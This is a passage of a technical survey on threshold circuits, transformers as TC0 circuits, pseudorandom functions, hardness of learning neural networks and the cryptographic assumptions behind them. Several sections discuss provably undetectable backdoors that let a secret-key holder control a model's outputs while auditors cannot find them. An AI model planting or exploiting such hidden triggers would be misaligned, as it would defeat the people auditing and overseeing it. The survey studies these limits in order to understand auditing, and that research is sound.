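# Pseudorandom functions and planted backdoors in constant-depth threshold circuits

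## Fixed-depth threshold circuits and the neural networks they describe

A threshold circuit is a network of gates, each of which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Theorists have studied these circuits since the 1980s, partly as a model of neural networks, because each gate is a simplified artificial neuron. A circuit has constant depth if the number of gates on the longest path from input to output stays the same however long the input gets. Transformers, the networks behind current large language models, also have constant depth, because the same stack of layers processes a text of ten words or ten thousand.

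Cryptographers have proved that some constant-depth threshold circuits compute pseudorandom functions, which are keyed functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones without the key. They have also proved that some of the learned models these circuits describe can carry a backdoor, a planted mechanism that lets the holder of a secret key control the model's behaviour on chosen inputs and that no efficient test can reveal. Most of these results depend on the assumption that particular mathematical problems are hard.

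### Circuits, gates and families

A Boolean circuit is a diagram of gates and wires, without loops, that turns input bits into output bits. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, measure circuits in the standard way, by size, which is the number of gates, and depth, which is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Depth is roughly the time the computation takes on a machine with unlimited parallel processors, since gates that do not depend on each other can run at once.

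A threshold gate has input bits y₁, …, yₘ, a weight aⱼ for each, and a threshold b. It outputs 1 exactly when a₁y₁ + … + aₘyₘ ≥ b. With every weight equal to 1, the gate computes AND when b = m, OR when b = 1, and majority when b is just above m/2. With a single input of weight −1 and b = 0, it computes NOT.

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a method that works for inputs of every length needs a circuit family, which is a sequence C₁, C₂, C₃, … with one circuit per length. The family has polynomial size if, for some fixed k, each circuit Cₙ has at most about nᵏ gates. If each circuit can be chosen independently, a family can solve problems that no computer program can, such as whether the n-th program in some list ever halts, because the right answer can be built into Cₙ as a constant. Theorists rule this out with a uniformity condition, which requires that a single algorithm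 with modest resources can construct every Cₙ from n.

TC0 is the class of functions that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. The smaller class AC0 has the same limits on depth and size but allows only NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. NC1, which contains TC0, allows only gates with at most two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length n.

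A two-layer circuit for the parity of four bits (whether the number of ones is odd) shows what threshold gates add. The first layer has four gates g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄, where gₖ outputs 1 if at least k of the four input bits are 1. The second layer has one gate, which outputs 1 if g₁ − g₂ + g₃ − g₄ ≥ 1.

| Ones in the input | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | g₁ − g₂ + g₃ − g₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
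| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same design computes the parity of n bits with n + 1 gates, still in two layers. Without threshold gates, an OR of ANDs needs a separate AND for each pattern with an odd number of 1s, which means eight ANDs for four bits and 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n bits. Extra layers reduce the size, but researchers proved in the 1980s that no constant number of layers makes it polynomial. So parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. It is also in NC1, because a circuit can combine the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on for log₂ n rounds.

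Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. As of March 2026, it was unknown whether NC1 contains anything more. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) described the separation of the two classes as a major open question.

### Arithmetic in constant depth

TC0 circuits can do a surprising amount of arithmetic despite their constant depth. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, lists addition, comparison, multiplication and division of two numbers, as well as the sum and product of n numbers, all for numbers whose length in bits is polynomial in n.

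Multiplying many numbers is the hard case, because the obvious methods multiply them one after another or in a tree, and the depth grows either way. Allender's *The Division Breakthroughs* explains a way around this that goes back to Beame, Cook and Hoover in the 1980s. The circuit replaces each long number with its remainders modulo many small primes; enough of these remainders determine the number. Modulo a prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed generator, so the circuit can multiply by adding exponents. For example, with the prime 7 and the generator 3, the numbers 2, 6 and 5 are 3², 3³ and 3⁵ modulo 7. The exponents add up to 10, which is equivalent to 4 because the powers of 3 repeat every six steps, and 3⁴ leaves remainder 4, as does 2 × 6 × 5 = 60. The primes are so small that a table of all the exponents fits in the circuit, and threshold gates are good at adding many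 exponents at once.

Division then reduces to products. To divide x by y, the circuit scales y by a power of two to get 1 − u, with u at most one half, and approximates 1/(1 − u) by the series 1 + u + u² + …, cut off after enough terms for the required accuracy. Each power of u is a product of many numbers.

Converting remainders back into ordinary binary was the obstacle for years, at least for circuits that a very simple algorithm can construct. Hesse, Allender and Barrington resolved it in 2002 by proving that division is in TC0 under the strictest of the usual uniformity conditions. *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* (Hesse, Allender and Barrington, 2014) withdrew part of one corollary but did not change the theorem.

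### Neural networks as threshold circuits

Most modern feedforward networks use the ReLU unit, which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and 0 if not. Two of these make a threshold gate. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, write z for the weighted sum minus the threshold and take

h(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z).

With whole-number weights and input bits, z is a whole number. If z is 0 or more, h(z) = (z + 1) − z = 1. If z is −1 or less, both terms vanish and h(z) = 0. Replacing every gate of a threshold circuit this way at most doubles the depth, so ReLU networks of constant depth and polynomial width can compute everything in TC0. (Between −1 and 0 the gadget outputs a fraction. That never happens when the inputs are bits, but it can happen in a network with real-valued inputs, and the equivalence does not cover those.)

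The other direction holds because a ReLU unit only multiplies, adds many numbers and compares the result with zero, and TC0 circuits can do each of these as long as the numbers have polynomially many bits. This limit on precision matters. Krishnan and Mossel give a product of n factors that a narrow ReLU network computes exactly in n + 1 layers, and they prove that a network of depth d and width w can match it only if wᵈ grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. Yet a TC0 circuit computes the first N bits of the same product with size polynomial in n and N, so the difficulty comes entirely from digits that no physical computer keeps.

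Transformers take more work to describe as threshold circuits. A transformer splits a text into n tokens (words or pieces of words) and stores a vector of numbers for each. In every layer, an operation called attention scores each pair of tokens, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the others. A small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately.

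Merrill and Sabharwal assume log precision, meaning that for an input of n tokens, each vector takes a number of bits proportional to log n. That is enough to record a position in the text but not the whole text. A string of c·log n bits has only nᶜ possible values, so a lookup table of polynomial size and depth three can compute any function of it. Such tables handle the score for a pair of tokens, the division that normalises the weights, and the feedforward step. Threshold circuits can also sum over all n tokens in a constant depth s. Each layer needs three rounds of tables and two sums, and the initial encoding of the tokens needs one more table. A transformer with d layers therefore becomes a threshold circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, which does not depend on n.

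This places the transformer in a circuit class but does not reduce the computation needed to run it. The lookup tables can be enormous, and the simulating circuit may be far larger than the network it simulates.

The containment of transformers in TC0 depends little on the assumption of log precision. Chiang proved that they stay in TC0 even when every number has polynomially many bits, using truncated power series to approximate the exponentials in attention and the square roots in normalisation.

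These results show only that a transformer can compute nothing outside TC0. A pseudorandom function in TC0 is of little interest for transformers unless some transformer can compute it, so the cryptographic results also require the converse. An ordinary transformer may be unable to compute everything in TC0, because on an input of n tokens it has only about n² pairs of tokens to work with, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or n¹⁰ gates. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) appended blank tokens to the input as working space and proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blanks recognise exactly the problems in uniform TC0.

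Their proof uses the fact that every problem in uniform TC0 corresponds to a logical formula about positions in the input, built with "for all", "there exists" and a quantifier meaning "for most pairs of positions". If the formula has k variables and the input has n positions, there are nᵏ ways to assign positions to the variables, and each assignment gets its own blank token. The token stores whether each part of the formula is true under that assignment. Each layer of the transformer evaluates one level of the formula. To evaluate a "for most" quantifier, attention averages over the tokens that agree on all the other variables, and the layer compares the resulting fraction with one half. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a formula with three variables, this requires a billion blank tokens.

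The theorem is about an idealised transformer, and the idealisations are worth having in view:

- Attention puts all its weight on the top-scoring tokens and splits ties evenly, where real (softmax) attention spreads some weight over everything. A real transformer can approximate this at any one length, but a fixed approximation breaks down as inputs get longer.
- Each sublayer can select parts of a vector before the normalisation step, a small change to the usual design.
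- The precision grows with log n, and the number of blanks is a polynomial that depends on the problem.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) removed the first of these by showing that softmax attention also reaches all of TC0, provided that the sharpness of the attention may change with the input length and that a simple algorithm constructs the transformer for each length. But if the number of bits per value stays constant while the input grows, padded transformers drop to AC0 and cannot even compute parity for every input length. Real hardware does use a constant number of bits, typically 16 or 32, so it is debatable which idealisation fits it better. Log precision seems the fairer description, because 16 bits is more than log n for inputs of realistic length.

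These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but they don't address whether training finds them. Liu and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on a tree of majority votes with 27 input bits. The transformers reached 79.7% accuracy, while a small network given only the share of ones in the input reached 80.0%. Adding training labels for the intermediate votes brought the transformers' accuracy close to perfect, so they could represent a better solution that ordinary training had missed.

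### Generating many tokens

A single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, has constant depth. A language model that writes a long answer feeds each token back in as input for the next pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that running a fixed transformer a constant number of times is still a constant-depth circuit. If the number of generated tokens grows with the input, so does the depth, and the result no longer applies. The researchers also trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a group with 60 elements, a task that theorists expect to lie beyond TC0. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length tested, up to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased it.

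So a limit on what TC0 can compute does not apply to a model that reasons at length before it answers. Hardness results carry over to deeper models more easily. If some constant-depth network is hard to predict, deeper models can be too, because they can contain that network.

### What "no efficient test" means

The designer of a cryptographic scheme chooses a number called the security parameter, usually written λ, which sets the length of the secret key and the size of everything else in the scheme. An algorithm is efficient if it runs in time at most polynomial in λ, and it may use randomness. A quantity is negligible if, for every fixed k, it falls below 1/λᵏ once λ is large enough. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not.

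A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives a sample from one of two sources, chosen by a fair coin flip, and guesses which source it came from. The sources might be the values of a keyed function and those of a truly random one, or the models produced by honest training and those produced by training that plants a backdoor. The distinguisher's advantage is the amount by which its probability of success exceeds one half, the success rate of random guessing. Some papers instead use the difference between its probabilities of answering "first source" in the two cases, which is twice as large. The two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient distinguisher has negligible advantage, and statistically indistinguishable if this holds even for distinguishers with unlimited running time.

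The advantage must be negligible, not merely small, because a tester who can draw fresh samples can repeat the test. With an advantage of 1/λ², the tester can repeat it about λ⁴ times and take the majority answer, which will almost certainly be right. A negligible advantage stays negligible after any polynomial number of repetitions.

All of these statements are about growing families. The definition guarantees that a fixed distinguisher's advantage eventually becomes tiny as λ increases, but it guarantees nothing at λ = 128 or for any one model. The claim "no efficient algorithm predicts this network" is false for every single network with a fixed input length, because a program could contain a finite table of all the network's outputs and look up each answer, though the table may be too large to store in practice. The limits on transformers, which Merrill and Sabharwal describe as asymptotic,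 have the same restriction, so a real transformer may solve a supposedly impossible problem when n is small. Applying a theorem to a particular trained network requires a concrete figure for how many operations the best known attack takes at that size.

Indistinguishability is also a property of sources, not of single objects, so the term doesn't apply to one model file on its own. A theorem can establish that an auditor who receives one file, from either an honest or a dishonest trainer, has almost no better than even odds of telling which trainer produced it.

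### The claim, and two kinds of access

One can conclude more broadly from the results on pseudorandom functions and backdoors that some fixed-depth networks have no substantially more efficient predictor or auditor. A predictor is an algorithm that finds the network's output on an input without running the network. An auditor is an algorithm that determines whether the network, or one of its outputs, has a given property, such as containing a backdoor.

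The claim has several versions, depending on what access the predictor or auditor has. With black-box access, it sees only inputs and outputs, like a customer using a model over the internet. With white-box access, it also sees the architecture and every weight.

Pseudorandomness matters directly for a black-box predictor because past outputs, even on inputs the predictor chose, may not help it predict the next one. A white-box predictor has everything needed to run the network, including any key stored in the weights, so it can always compute the output that way, and the only open question is whether there is a faster method. An auditor can't rely on running the network, because testing one input after another may not reveal a trigger that only a key holder can find.

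Anyone who has a network's weights can run it, and so can answer any query a black-box auditor might make. A proof that no efficient white-box auditor exists therefore rules out efficient black-box auditors too. A proof that covers only black-box auditors leaves open whether reading the weights would expose the backdoor.

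## Pseudorandom functions and predictors that see only inputs and outputs

In 1950 Alan Turing described a program on a Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. The program used only 1,000 units of storage, yet Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to "predict any replies to untried values". The survey *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen, 2017) opens with this challenge. The definition of a pseudorandom function (PRF), which Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced in 1984, makes the challenge precise. They also showed how to build a PRF from any pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its input.

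### The distinguishing game

Take a family of functions Fₖ, one for each key k of λ bits, where each function maps n input bits to one output bit. Anyone who knows k can compute Fₖ quickly. The definition uses a game between a referee and a tester:

1. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a random key k and sets f = Fₖ. On tails, f is a truly random function, with a separate coin flip for each of the 2ⁿ inputs.
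2. The tester sends inputs one at a time and receives the value of f at each. It may choose each input in the light of the earlier answers.
3. The tester guesses heads or tails.

The family is a PRF if every efficient tester has negligible advantage. The tester knows the design of the family, so the key is the only secret. (The referee doesn't have to write out a random function in advance. Flipping a coin for each new input, and repeating the old answer for an old one, has the same effect.)

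The definition of a PRF depends entirely on the limit on the tester's running time, because a tester with unlimited time could tell the function from a random one. With 128-bit keys the family has at most 2¹²⁸ members, and the tester could try every key against the answers. About 150 one-bit answers would be enough. A given key matches 150 random bits with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰, so the chance that any key fits a random function's answers is at most 2⁻²², or about one in four million.

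A weak PRF only has to look random to a tester who receives pairs (x, f(x)) at independent random x and cannot choose the inputs. Some weak PRFs are not PRFs. For example, we can change the values of any weak PRF with 128-bit inputs at λ fixed inputs so that they spell out the key. A tester who sees a million random inputs will almost certainly see none of these inputs, so the altered function is still a weak PRF. But a tester who can choose inputs can read the key with λ queries. So a weak PRF is enough against someone who observes random traffic, but not against a customer who probes the model.

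### Why a learner would break a pseudorandom function

A predictor without the weights has to learn from the network's past outputs. In learning theory, a learner first queries the function or receives random examples of it, then produces a hypothesis h, a program that predicts the output on any input. An improper learner may produce any efficient program as its hypothesis, whether or not its form resembles the original function's. The relevant hardness results are those for improper learners, since users don't care how a predictor works inside.

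No efficient learner, proper or improper, can predict a PRF noticeably better than guessing, because a learner that did could be used to distinguish the PRF efficiently from a truly random function. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, credit this argument to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper on the theory of learning.

Suppose a learner makes q queries to Fₖ and produces a predictor h that agrees with Fₖ on a random input with probability 1/2 + β. The tester runs this learner, passing its queries to the referee and the answers back. Once it has h, the tester picks a random input x\*, queries the referee for f(x\*), and guesses "keyed" if h(x\*) = f(x\*) and "random" if not.

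If f is Fₖ, the prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + β, so the tester answers "keyed" at least that often. If f is random, then f(x\*) is a coin flip unrelated to anything the learner saw, unless x\* happens to be one of the q inputs already queried. That happens with probability at most q/2ⁿ, so the tester answers "keyed" with probability at most 1/2 + q/2ⁿ⁺¹. The two cases differ by at least

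β − q/2ⁿ⁺¹.

A learner that predicts fresh one-bit labels with 60% accuracy has β = 0.1. With 128-bit inputs and 2⁴⁰ queries (about a trillion), the second term is 2⁻⁸⁹. The tester answers "keyed" 60% of the time for the keyed function and 50% of the time for the random one. Its advantage, here and below the difference between these two probabilities, is 0.1. If the learner reaches 60% for every key, the tester can check h on 1,000 fresh inputs and answer "keyed" when at least 550 predictions are right. It will then be wrong in fewer than one in a thousand games.

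The argument also works for a learner with 50.1% accuracy, or for any β that shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial. It still works if the predictor chooses the test input itself, from those it has not already queried. So the predictor cannot find even one new input on which it does noticeably better than guessing. For a weak PRF, the same proof rules out learners that receive random examples, but not learners that make queries.

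The theorem thus rules out any efficient predictor that lacks the key. "Efficient" allows any running time polynomial in λ, so the predictor may use far more compute than the network. If evaluating Fₖ takes λ² steps, a predictor that takes λ¹⁰ steps still does no better than guessing once λ is large enough. At λ = 128, those figures would be 2¹⁴ and 2⁷⁰ steps, although the theorem is asymptotic and does not cover any single λ. The result for black-box access is therefore stronger than the claim that some networks have no predictor that uses materially less compute, because no polynomial amount of extra compute helps.

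The theorem does not rule out a predictor that has the weights, since that predictor can run the network, or one that searches through all the keys. It applies to a randomly chosen key, so some keys may give functions that are easy to predict, as long as the probability of choosing one of them is negligible. It covers only networks built to compute a PRF, a much narrower class than networks in general.

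### Threshold circuits that resist learning

The theorem applies to TC0 because constant-depth threshold circuits can compute PRFs, assuming that certain problems about numbers or lattices are hard. The earliest hardness results for TC0 used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Kearns and Valiant observed that anyone can therefore produce any number of labelled examples of the decryption function by encrypting random bits and recording each ciphertext with its bit. A learner that generalised from these examples would decrypt new messages without the private key. They concluded that an efficient learner for constant-depth threshold circuits would break well-known cryptosystems, including RSA.

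In this argument the hard inputs are ciphertexts, which can be a tiny and unusual fraction of all inputs. A learner might fail on them and still do well on typical inputs. Kharitonov addressed this in the 1990s by proving hardness results for uniformly random inputs, using a pseudorandom generator that is secure if factoring large numbers is hard.

Quantum computers can factor efficiently, so Kharitonov's result does not apply to quantum learners. It also seemed that quantum learners might do better because they can use quantum examples. A quantum example is a superposition of all inputs together with their labels, and it lets a learner find some patterns very fast. For example, an ordinary learner needs about n examples to learn the parity of a hidden subset of n bits, but a quantum learner needs only a constant number. In 2005 Scott Aaronson listed the quantum learnability of TC0 and AC0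 among ten challenges for quantum computing theory.

Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits*, gave a negative answer under cryptographic assumptions. They kept the tester described above but had to replace part of the proof. One quantum query can involve every input at once, so there is no list of queried inputs for x\* to avoid. They counted information instead. A learner that makes q quantum queries about n-bit inputs gains at most about nq bits of information about a table of 2ⁿ random bits, and so it predicts a random function with probability at most

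1/2 + √(nq/2ⁿ).

For n = 128 and q = 2⁴⁰, the excess over one half is about 2⁻⁴⁰, far below the 0.1 of a learner with 60% accuracy.

They then took a PRF that Banerjee, Peikert and Rosen had built from lattice problems, cut its output to one bit, and proved that TC0 circuits can compute it. The PRF's security depends on the hardness of ring-LWE, a version of learning with errors that uses polynomials. If no quantum computer can solve ring-LWE in polynomial time, no quantum learner can learn TC0 in polynomial time. This holds even if the inputs are uniformly random, the learner can choose its queries, and it only has to be right slightly more than half the time.

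Arunachalam and colleagues also used the encryption argument to prove hardness for threshold circuits of depth two. Decryption in an LWE-based scheme takes an inner product with the private key and checks whether the result is close to zero, which two layers can do. The hardness again holds only for specially chosen input distributions.

### Shallow ReLU networks

Hardness results for TC0 don't automatically apply to ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, because such a network is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1 as an input crosses zero. Daniely and Vardi (2021) found a way around this problem in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, and Chen and colleagues extended it to learners that make queries.

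Let f be a hard function on bits and let z be a vector of real numbers drawn from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. The network computes a continuous approximation s(z) to the signs of the entries of z, where a positive entry stands for 1 and a negative one for 0. It also computes a penalty b(z), which is large whenever some entry is so close to zero that the approximation fails. Its output is

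ReLU(f(s(z)) − b(z)).

Near the boundaries the penalty pushes the output to 0, and elsewhere the output is f at the signs of z. A tester who can query only f can therefore answer any query about the whole network by looking up f at the signs of z and computing the penalty. So a learner for the network would give a learner for f. The construction adds two hidden layers, which are layers of units between the input and the output.

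*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, November 2026) added another result, for inputs drawn uniformly from a finite grid of whole numbers. In all the results below, the labels are noise-free and the learner may output any efficient hypothesis.

| Hidden layers | Inputs | Learner's access | Assumed hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random bits | Random examples | Learning with rounding | Chen and colleagues |
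| 2 | Gaussian | Random examples | Learning with rounding | Chen and colleagues |
| 2 | Uniform on a finite grid | Random examples | Worst-case lattice problems, for quantum computers | Qian |
| 3 | Gaussian | Random examples | Breaking local pseudorandom generators | Daniely and Vardi |
| 6 | Gaussian | Queries | Decisional Diffie–Hellman | Chen and colleagues |
| A larger constant | Gaussian | Queries | Learning with errors | Chen and colleagues |

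(Learning with rounding is a relative of LWE in which rounding takes the place of random noise. In a local pseudorandom generator, each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Decisional Diffie–Hellman is an assumption about exponentiation in groups, which a quantum computer could break.)

The rows with queries apply to a customer who probes a model, and the known hardness results there need more layers. The figure of six hidden layers comes from a PRF in threshold circuits of depth four, plus the two extra layers. Four is the smallest depth at which researchers have a PRF from a widely believed assumption, and whether depth three is enough has been an open question since the 1990s. An efficient algorithm from 2021 learns any network with one hidden layer from queries on Gaussian inputs. So if the Diffie–Hellman assumption holds, queries stop being enough somewhere between two and six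 hidden layers.

Chen and colleagues also proved a bound for two hidden layers that needs no assumption, but it covers only statistical-query learners. These learners work from estimates of averages over the data rather than from individual examples, much as gradient descent with noise does. They need either more than polynomially many queries or extremely precise answers. Chen and colleagues call the simplest version of this bound "somewhat unconvincing" because its networks hide a parity function, which a learner that looks at individual examples can recover by solving linear equations. They gave a second proof using functions from learning with rounding, for which no such shortcut is known.

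Qian's proof shows how the tester works when the labels are numbers rather than bits. The labels are fractions between 0 and 1, in steps of 1/q for a prime q, and they look random to anyone without the key. The proof assumes a learner that reaches an average squared error of at most 1/100 with probability at least 2/3. On truly random labels, no hypothesis can get below the variance of the labels, which is at least 2/27 (about 0.074). The tester trains the learner, measures its average error on 10,000 fresh examples, and outputs "keyed" if the error is at most 0.05. Its advantage would be more than one half, which would break the underlying lattice problem.

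The lattice assumption is standard, and the same family of networks is hard to learn from any polynomial number of random examples. Earlier hardness proofs for learning with rounding could keep the modulus small only by fixing a limit on the number of examples in advance. However, the result does not cover learners that can make queries, and the networks are enormous. The prime q grows like λ⁶⁴ and the number of input coordinates like λ¹⁶¹. Even at λ = 8, one input would have more than 10¹⁶⁰ coordinates. Qian chose these exponents to keep the proof simple and expects a finer analysis to lower them. As it stands, the theorem settles a question about growth rates but gives no evidence about any network that could fit in a computer.

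### What changes without threshold gates

Constant depth alone does not make a function hard to learn. Linial, Mansour and Nisan found an algorithm that learns AC0 circuits, which have constant depth but no threshold gates, from uniformly random examples in quasipolynomial time. This means the number of steps is about n raised to some fixed power of log n. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is roughly 10³⁰, which is impractical but far less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

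The algorithm compares the unknown function with parities. Write the function c with outputs +1 and −1. For each set S of input positions, its Fourier coefficient is the average over all x of

c(x) · (−1)^(number of ones of x in S).

The Fourier coefficient of c on a set S of input positions measures how well the parity of the bits in S predicts c. The squares of all 2ⁿ coefficients add up to 1. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that for a function in AC0, nearly all of this total comes from small sets, with at most a power of log n positions. The learner estimates the coefficient of each small set from its examples, then predicts the sign of the sum of the matching parities, weighted by those estimates.

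A family in AC0 therefore cannot be even a weak PRF against quasipolynomial-time testers. It could still be secure against polynomial-time testers, and Kharitonov showed that the algorithm is close to the best possible if factoring is hard enough. Arunachalam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for quantum learners aiming for at least two-thirds accuracy. They had to assume that ring-LWE resists attacks running much longer than polynomial time, because the lattice problem inside their n-input AC0 circuits has dimension only a power of log n.

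The same researchers showed that no quasipolynomial-time algorithm can learn TC0 if ring-LWE is also hard for quasipolynomial-time quantum algorithms. Under that assumption, quasipolynomial-time learning, the only general shortcut known for constant-depth circuits, becomes impossible once threshold gates are added.

### An auditor who reads the whole truth table

PRFs limit black-box auditors as well as predictors. If an efficient auditor could detect a property that the keyed functions have and random functions lack, it would be a tester that can tell the two apart, which the security of the PRF rules out. In the 1990s, Razborov and Rudich extended this argument to an auditor who sees the function's entire truth table, the list of its outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs. They wanted to explain why nobody could prove that particular functions lie outside classes such as TC0.

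They noticed that the successful proofs for weaker classes all contained a test that separates simple functions from random ones. Loff, Sherif and colleagues (2026), in *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove*, define such a test as a property of truth tables that meets three conditions:

- **Useful:** no function in the class has the property, while the function that the proof is about does.
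- **Large:** a noticeable fraction of all functions have it.
- **Constructive:** an efficient algorithm can check it from the truth table, in time polynomial in the table's length 2ⁿ.

A proof that supplies such a property is a natural proof. The proof that parity is not in AC0 is natural, and the property it uses can be called robustness. A function is robust if fixing all but √n of its input bits never makes it constant, whichever bits and values are chosen. Parity is robust because flipping any free bit changes it. The difficult part of the proof is showing that functions in AC0 are not robust once n is large. A random function is almost always robust. For n = 100, there are fewer than 2¹⁵⁹ ways to fix 90 of the bits, and each leaves 1,024 random outputs, which all agree with probability 2⁻¹⁰²³. Robustness is also constructive, because checking it means going through at most 3ⁿ ways to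 fix some of the bits, which is less than the square of the table's length.

A natural property for TC0 would break any PRF in TC0. A tester could read the truth table of f and output "random" if f has the property. It would never output "random" for a keyed function, because the property is useful, but it would do so for a noticeable fraction of random functions, because the property is large. That fraction is the tester's advantage in distinguishing random functions from keyed ones.

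The tester in this argument reads all 2ⁿ outputs, but the ordinary definition of a PRF allows only polynomially many queries. The argument therefore needs a PRF with stronger security, as Loff and colleagues stress. The standard remedy is to keep the key long but restrict inputs to, say, n = λᵋ bits for a small constant ε, setting the unused input bits to 0. The truth table then has 2^(λᵋ) entries, and the PRF must withstand testers that run for that many steps, which is more than polynomial but far fewer than the 2^λ steps needed to search through the keys. Cryptographers believe that TC0 contains functions this secure.

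An auditor might ask whether any small circuit of a given kind could have produced a table. The property "no small circuit computes this table" is useful by definition. It is also large, because almost all functions of n bits need circuits with about 2ⁿ/n gates, which *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) recounts that Claude Shannon showed in 1949. If the PRFs exist, the property therefore cannot be constructive, so an auditor with a function's complete table and time polynomial in the table's length cannot reliably tell whether a small threshold circuit computes it.

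The argument does not cover other properties, and backdoors in particular need separate proofs. But for circuit classes like TC0, auditing truth tables and predicting outputs are closely related. Carmosino and colleagues proved in 2016 that a strong enough natural property for such a class yields a learner that queries the function and predicts its outputs on random inputs.

This also helps explain why so much about TC0 is still open, including whether NC1 is any larger. A proof that some function lies outside TC0 would have to avoid being natural. Loff and colleagues obtained a barrier that needs no assumption, but it holds only against weak auditors. They constructed a pseudorandom function in circuits of constant depth and less than exponential size, and proved that it fools every AC0 circuit whose size is polynomial in the table's length, even one that reads the whole table. No comparable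 proof exists for auditors that can run any polynomial-time computation. Such a proof would have to settle one of the central open problems of computer science, because PRFs can exist only if P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

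## The hardness assumptions behind the results

Pseudorandom functions exist only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Every proof that a network computes one therefore starts from an unproved assumption, as do most proofs that a backdoor is undetectable. Such a proof shows that anyone who broke the construction could also solve a problem that researchers believe is hard. A result is "provable under standard assumptions" if it has such a proof and the problem has withstood years of public attempts to solve it.

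### What a conditional proof establishes

The core of the proof is a reduction, an algorithm that solves the hard problem by running an attack on the construction as a subroutine. Reductions can be chained. A learner that predicted Qian's networks could be turned into a tester for their labels, the tester into an algorithm for noisy linear equations, and that algorithm into one for finding short vectors in lattices. So if there is no such algorithm for lattices, the learner can't exist either.

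A reduction can lose much of an attack's strength. In Qian's chain, the step from labels to noisy equations keeps only about 1/q of the advantage, and q grows like λ⁶⁴. The asymptotic theorem still holds because this loss is polynomial. But at λ = 8, an attack with advantage one half would shrink to about 2⁻¹⁹³, which is too small to count as a break of any lattice problem, so the proof gives no assurance at that size.

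Every assumption also includes a limit on the attacker's time. The mildest version rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. Some theorems need a problem that resists quasipolynomial time, such as n^(log n), and others need one that resists 2^(nᵋ) steps for some fixed ε > 0. A new algorithm can refute a strong version and leave a mild one standing. (Researchers call a running time subexponential if it grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. This includes 2^(n/log n), which is far longer than 2^√n when n is large.)

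### One-way functions, factoring and Diffie–Hellman

A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm can find an input that f maps to the same output, except with negligible probability. PRFs exist if and only if one-way functions do, but the general construction takes one step per input bit, so its depth grows with the input length. Cryptographers have had to make more specific assumptions to construct PRFs in TC0.

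The factoring assumption is that no efficient algorithm can recover two large random primes from their product. The decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption is that no efficient algorithm given gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g, where g is a fixed number whose powers form a group with a prime number of elements. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so they form a group of 11 elements. If a = 3 and b = 4, the algorithm is given 8 and 16, and gᵃᵇ is 2¹² = 2 modulo 23. Checking every case is easy in this group but infeasible in one with about 2²⁵⁶ elements. Naor and Reingold built PRFs in TC0 from each assumption.

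In 1994, Peter Shor found polynomial-time quantum algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms (recovering a from gᵃ), so the Naor–Reingold PRFs are secure only against classical attackers.

The record factorisations of 2026 on classical computers concern particular key sizes. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes work that is also limited to particular key sizes and leaves keys of 2,048 bits or more secure. An asymptotic assumption can hold even if keys of any fixed size are broken, because the designer can choose a larger λ.

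*Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's Cogentic, a system of AI agents, proved that factoring a number N takes at most about exp(c·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps. The best earlier proven bound, from 1992, had one half for both exponents. Practical factoring programs already ran at the faster rate, but without a complete proof. Neither rate is polynomial in the number of digits.

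The security of elliptic curves, another common source of groups for Diffie–Hellman, is in more doubt. According to *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026), the US National Security Agency announced "recent discoveries" that affect elliptic curves but not RSA. The TC0 constructions multiply numbers modulo a prime rather than use elliptic curves, so a weakness specific to curves does not affect them.

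### Learning with errors and its variants

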